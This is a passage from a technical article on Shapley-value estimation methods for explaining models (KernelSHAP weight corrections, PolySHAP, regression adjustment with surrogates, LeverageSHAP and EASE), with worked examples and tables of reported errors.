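The denominator is the probability that S is sampled at least once. Using the kernel weights directly ignores this probability, and Olsen and Jullum found that the direct weights perform poorly unless the sample contains nearly every coalition.

With ten features, for example, a given single-feature coalition has a probability of 0.0196 per draw. After 100 draws, the formula gives it a weight of 2.27 whether it came up once or five times. A given coalition of five features is 70 times less likely to be drawn, and its weight is 1.01. Coalitions of the same size therefore get the same weight, and the weights approach the kernel weights as L grows.

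The gain should be largest when the sample covers a large share of all possible coalitions, because repeats are then common. With 784 pixels and 7,838 draws, few coalitions are likely to repeat except those with one pixel or all but one. All other coalitions have weights very close to 1 with or without the correction.

Olsen and Jullum tested the new weights on boosted trees with 10 features, a linear model with 20 and a random forest with 11. They drew missing features from their distribution given the present ones, so even the linear model's game was not additive when its features were correlated. Their best version reached the same mean absolute error with fewer distinct coalitions than each existing one:

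| Compared with | Coalitions saved |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without pairing | 50% to 95% |
| KernelSHAP with pairing | 25% to 50% |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 5% to 50% |

The savings depended on the budget and on how strongly the features were correlated. In one setting with ten features, 250 coalitions gave estimates as accurate as 500 from the SHAP library's method. Part of that gain came from a second change, which matters only when the number of features is even. Olsen and Jullum's version pairs coalitions that contain exactly half the features, and version 0.46.0 of the library did not. The random forest has an odd number of features, so this change doesn't affect it, but the new weights still clearly improved accuracy there, especially at larger budgets.

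These savings are useful for small tables. Olsen and Jullum did not test neural networks, and how the weights work gives little reason to expect a similar saving on an image with hundreds of separate pixels.

### Fitting more than an additive game

The changes so far keep the additive fit. A surrogate is a simpler function f that approximates v and has Shapley values that are easy to compute. If f includes interactions, it may leave smaller residuals than an additive game does.

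PolySHAP, the extension of KernelSHAP by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, adds products of features to the regression and then splits each product's coefficient equally among its features. Suppose we add the product z₁z₂z₃ for the toy game v = 2z₁ + z₂ + 6z₁z₂z₃. The three single-feature coalitions determine the coefficients 2, 1 and 0, and the constraint leaves 6 for the product. Splitting the 6 equally gives the exact Shapley values after five network evaluations. KernelSHAP's average squared error at that budget was 21.6.

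This works because we knew which product to add. Including every two-feature product gives the same estimates as paired KernelSHAP. Improving on pairing requires interactions of order three or higher, and 784 pixels have about 80 million triples, so a user with that many features has to group them or choose a small set of interactions.

Regression adjustment, the method of Witter and colleagues, allows any surrogate whose Shapley values are cheap to compute, including a large ensemble of decision trees. It uses the linearity of Shapley values, by which φ(v) = φ(f) + φ(v − f). The first part comes directly from the surrogate, and random coalitions are needed only for the second. If f matches v on the baseline and the full input, the estimate from n coalitions is

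$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{a_i(S_k)}{q(S_k)}\bigl[v(S_k) - f(S_k)\bigr]$$

Here q(S) is the probability of drawing S, and aᵢ(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula for feature i. The coefficient is positive if S contains i and negative otherwise.

If f does not match v at the two endpoints, each feature also gets an equal share of the difference.

The correction removes the surrogate's error. Suppose a surrogate for the toy game has a joint effect of 5 instead of 6, so each of its Shapley values is too low by 1/3. The surrogate differs from v only on the full input, where v is already known, and dividing that difference equally among the three features restores the correct values of 4, 3 and 2. In general, the sampling error is proportional to the size of v − f. If a fixed surrogate makes the sampled differences a tenth as large, the same accuracy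 takes a hundredth of the evaluations.

Fitting and correcting f on the same coalitions would bias the estimates, because f fits those coalitions better than the rest. Witter and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting: they split the sample into ten parts, fit a surrogate to nine, estimate the correction on the tenth, and average the results over all ten choices. This makes the estimates unbiased but requires fitting ten surrogates. For trees, skipping cross-fitting was 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast but typically gave 1.8 times the error.

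With an additive surrogate and no cross-fitting, the correction is always zero and the method is exactly LeverageSHAP. Comparing additive and tree surrogates therefore tests whether a better fit reduces the number of evaluations needed.

### Results on neural networks

The table shows the mean NMSE of the regression-based methods on the four neural networks in Witter and colleagues' experiment, which also produced the comparison of KernelSHAP and sampling on tabular data with 40 evaluations per feature. The last two columns use cross-fitting.

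| Dataset | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | Additive surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | 1.57 × 10⁻³ | 5.43 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.74 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Forest fires | 6.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.54 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 2.30 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.99 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bike sharing | 2.81 × 10⁻³ | 1.91 × 10⁻³ | 2.20 × 10⁻³ | 6.20 × 10⁻⁴ |

Replacing the additive surrogate with trees cut the error by a factor of 48 on the Adult data, 3.5 on bike sharing and 1.9 on forest fires. It made no difference on the real estate data, where the additive surrogate was already accurate to about 0.01%.

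The two versions also draw their coalitions differently. The additive one uses leverage scores, while the tree one uses probabilities chosen by Witter and colleagues, which for Shapley values are the intermediate distribution. According to the error formula, with 14 features this change can lower the error by at most about a third in large samples. Most of the gain on the Adult and bike sharing data must therefore come from the better fit.

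This is good evidence that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations on some neural networks because of the limits of its additive fit. On the Adult data, KernelSHAP's error is 90 times the tree surrogate's, although evaluating every coalition would take less than 90 times the budget.

Averaged over the experiment's eight datasets, the tree surrogate's error was 11 times lower than Shapley sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. For half of the datasets, the model being explained was a random forest, which a tree surrogate should approximate especially well. On the NHANES forest, its error was about 390 times lower than KernelSHAP's.

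Trees need enough coalitions to learn from, and at the smallest budgets the tree surrogate did worse than KernelSHAP. The networks in the table have at most 15 features, so this experiment does not address the much harder question of whether trees could learn the game of a network with 784 pixels from a few thousand coalitions.

### The lowest variance for a given surrogate

A better fit and a better choice of coalitions both reduce the same error term. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many estimators have a leading squared error of V/m, with

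$$V(q,h) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_q\!\left[\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\bigl(v(S)-h(S)\bigr)\right]$$

Here q is again the sampling distribution and h is a surrogate, which may be implicit in the estimator. It is zero for unbiased KernelSHAP, the best-fitting additive game for KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, and the function the user fits for regression adjustment.

Liu and colleagues treat the minimum of V over a chosen set of distributions and surrogates as the best achievable leading error. This minimum depends on the set chosen, and V can be zero if the surrogates include v itself, a case the analysis excludes.

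For an additive surrogate and sampling distributions that depend only on coalition size, the best probability of drawing size s is proportional to √(Rₛ/(s(d − s))). In the smooth game with 784 pixels, this lowers the error × N only from LeverageSHAP's 131 to 121. Shapley sampling still needs about 360 times fewer evaluations, because it draws whole feature orders and the 121 is a minimum only for coalitions drawn independently. Liu and colleagues treat designs that draw several coalitions together as a separate problem.

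Changing the surrogate helps much more in this game. One of the two surrogates that Liu and colleagues test adds the terms log(1 + s) and (s/d)² to an additive game. The (s/d)² term reproduces the smooth game exactly and adds only one coefficient. Its Shapley values are easy to compute because a term that depends only on coalition size is split equally among all features.

The formula V/m leaves out a remainder, which Liu and colleagues bound for versions of the two regressions that add a small penalty for numerical stability. If v is bounded and V grows in proportion to d, budgets of order d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP and d log² d for LeverageSHAP are enough to make the remainder negligible. V/m then describes the error well, but these budgets do not guarantee any particular accuracy.

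The constants in these budgets are unknown. If they were all 1 and the logarithms were natural, the budgets for 784 pixels would be about 1.5 million coalitions for KernelSHAP and 35,000 for LeverageSHAP. Both figures come from upper bounds, so the difference may overstate how much sooner LeverageSHAP converges.

Liu and colleagues also turn the formula into an estimator, EASE. It uses 20% of the budget on a first sample to estimate the best probability for each coalition size. It then draws the remaining coalitions with those probabilities, fits the surrogate to minimize V, and corrects it with cross-fitting.

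In an artificial game with 40 features and many high-order interactions, EASE had a lower error than PolySHAP with all two-feature interactions, although both used the same kind of surrogate. It also had a lower error than regression adjustment with the same additive surrogate. That advantage shrank as single-feature effects and two-feature interactions made up more of the game. This fits the theory, because smaller residuals leave less to gain from choosing the coalitions well.

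Liu and colleagues also explained a vision transformer's predictions for 30 CIFAR-10 images, each divided into 16 patches, and computed the exact Shapley values by enumeration. The version of EASE with the two size terms had the lowest error over most of the range, up to 3,200 evaluations per image. They report the errors only as curves and give no number for the evaluations saved. The result shows that a simple surrogate can work well on a large network when there are few features, but the experiment did not test the hundreds of separate pixels on which KernelSHAP fell behind in 2019.
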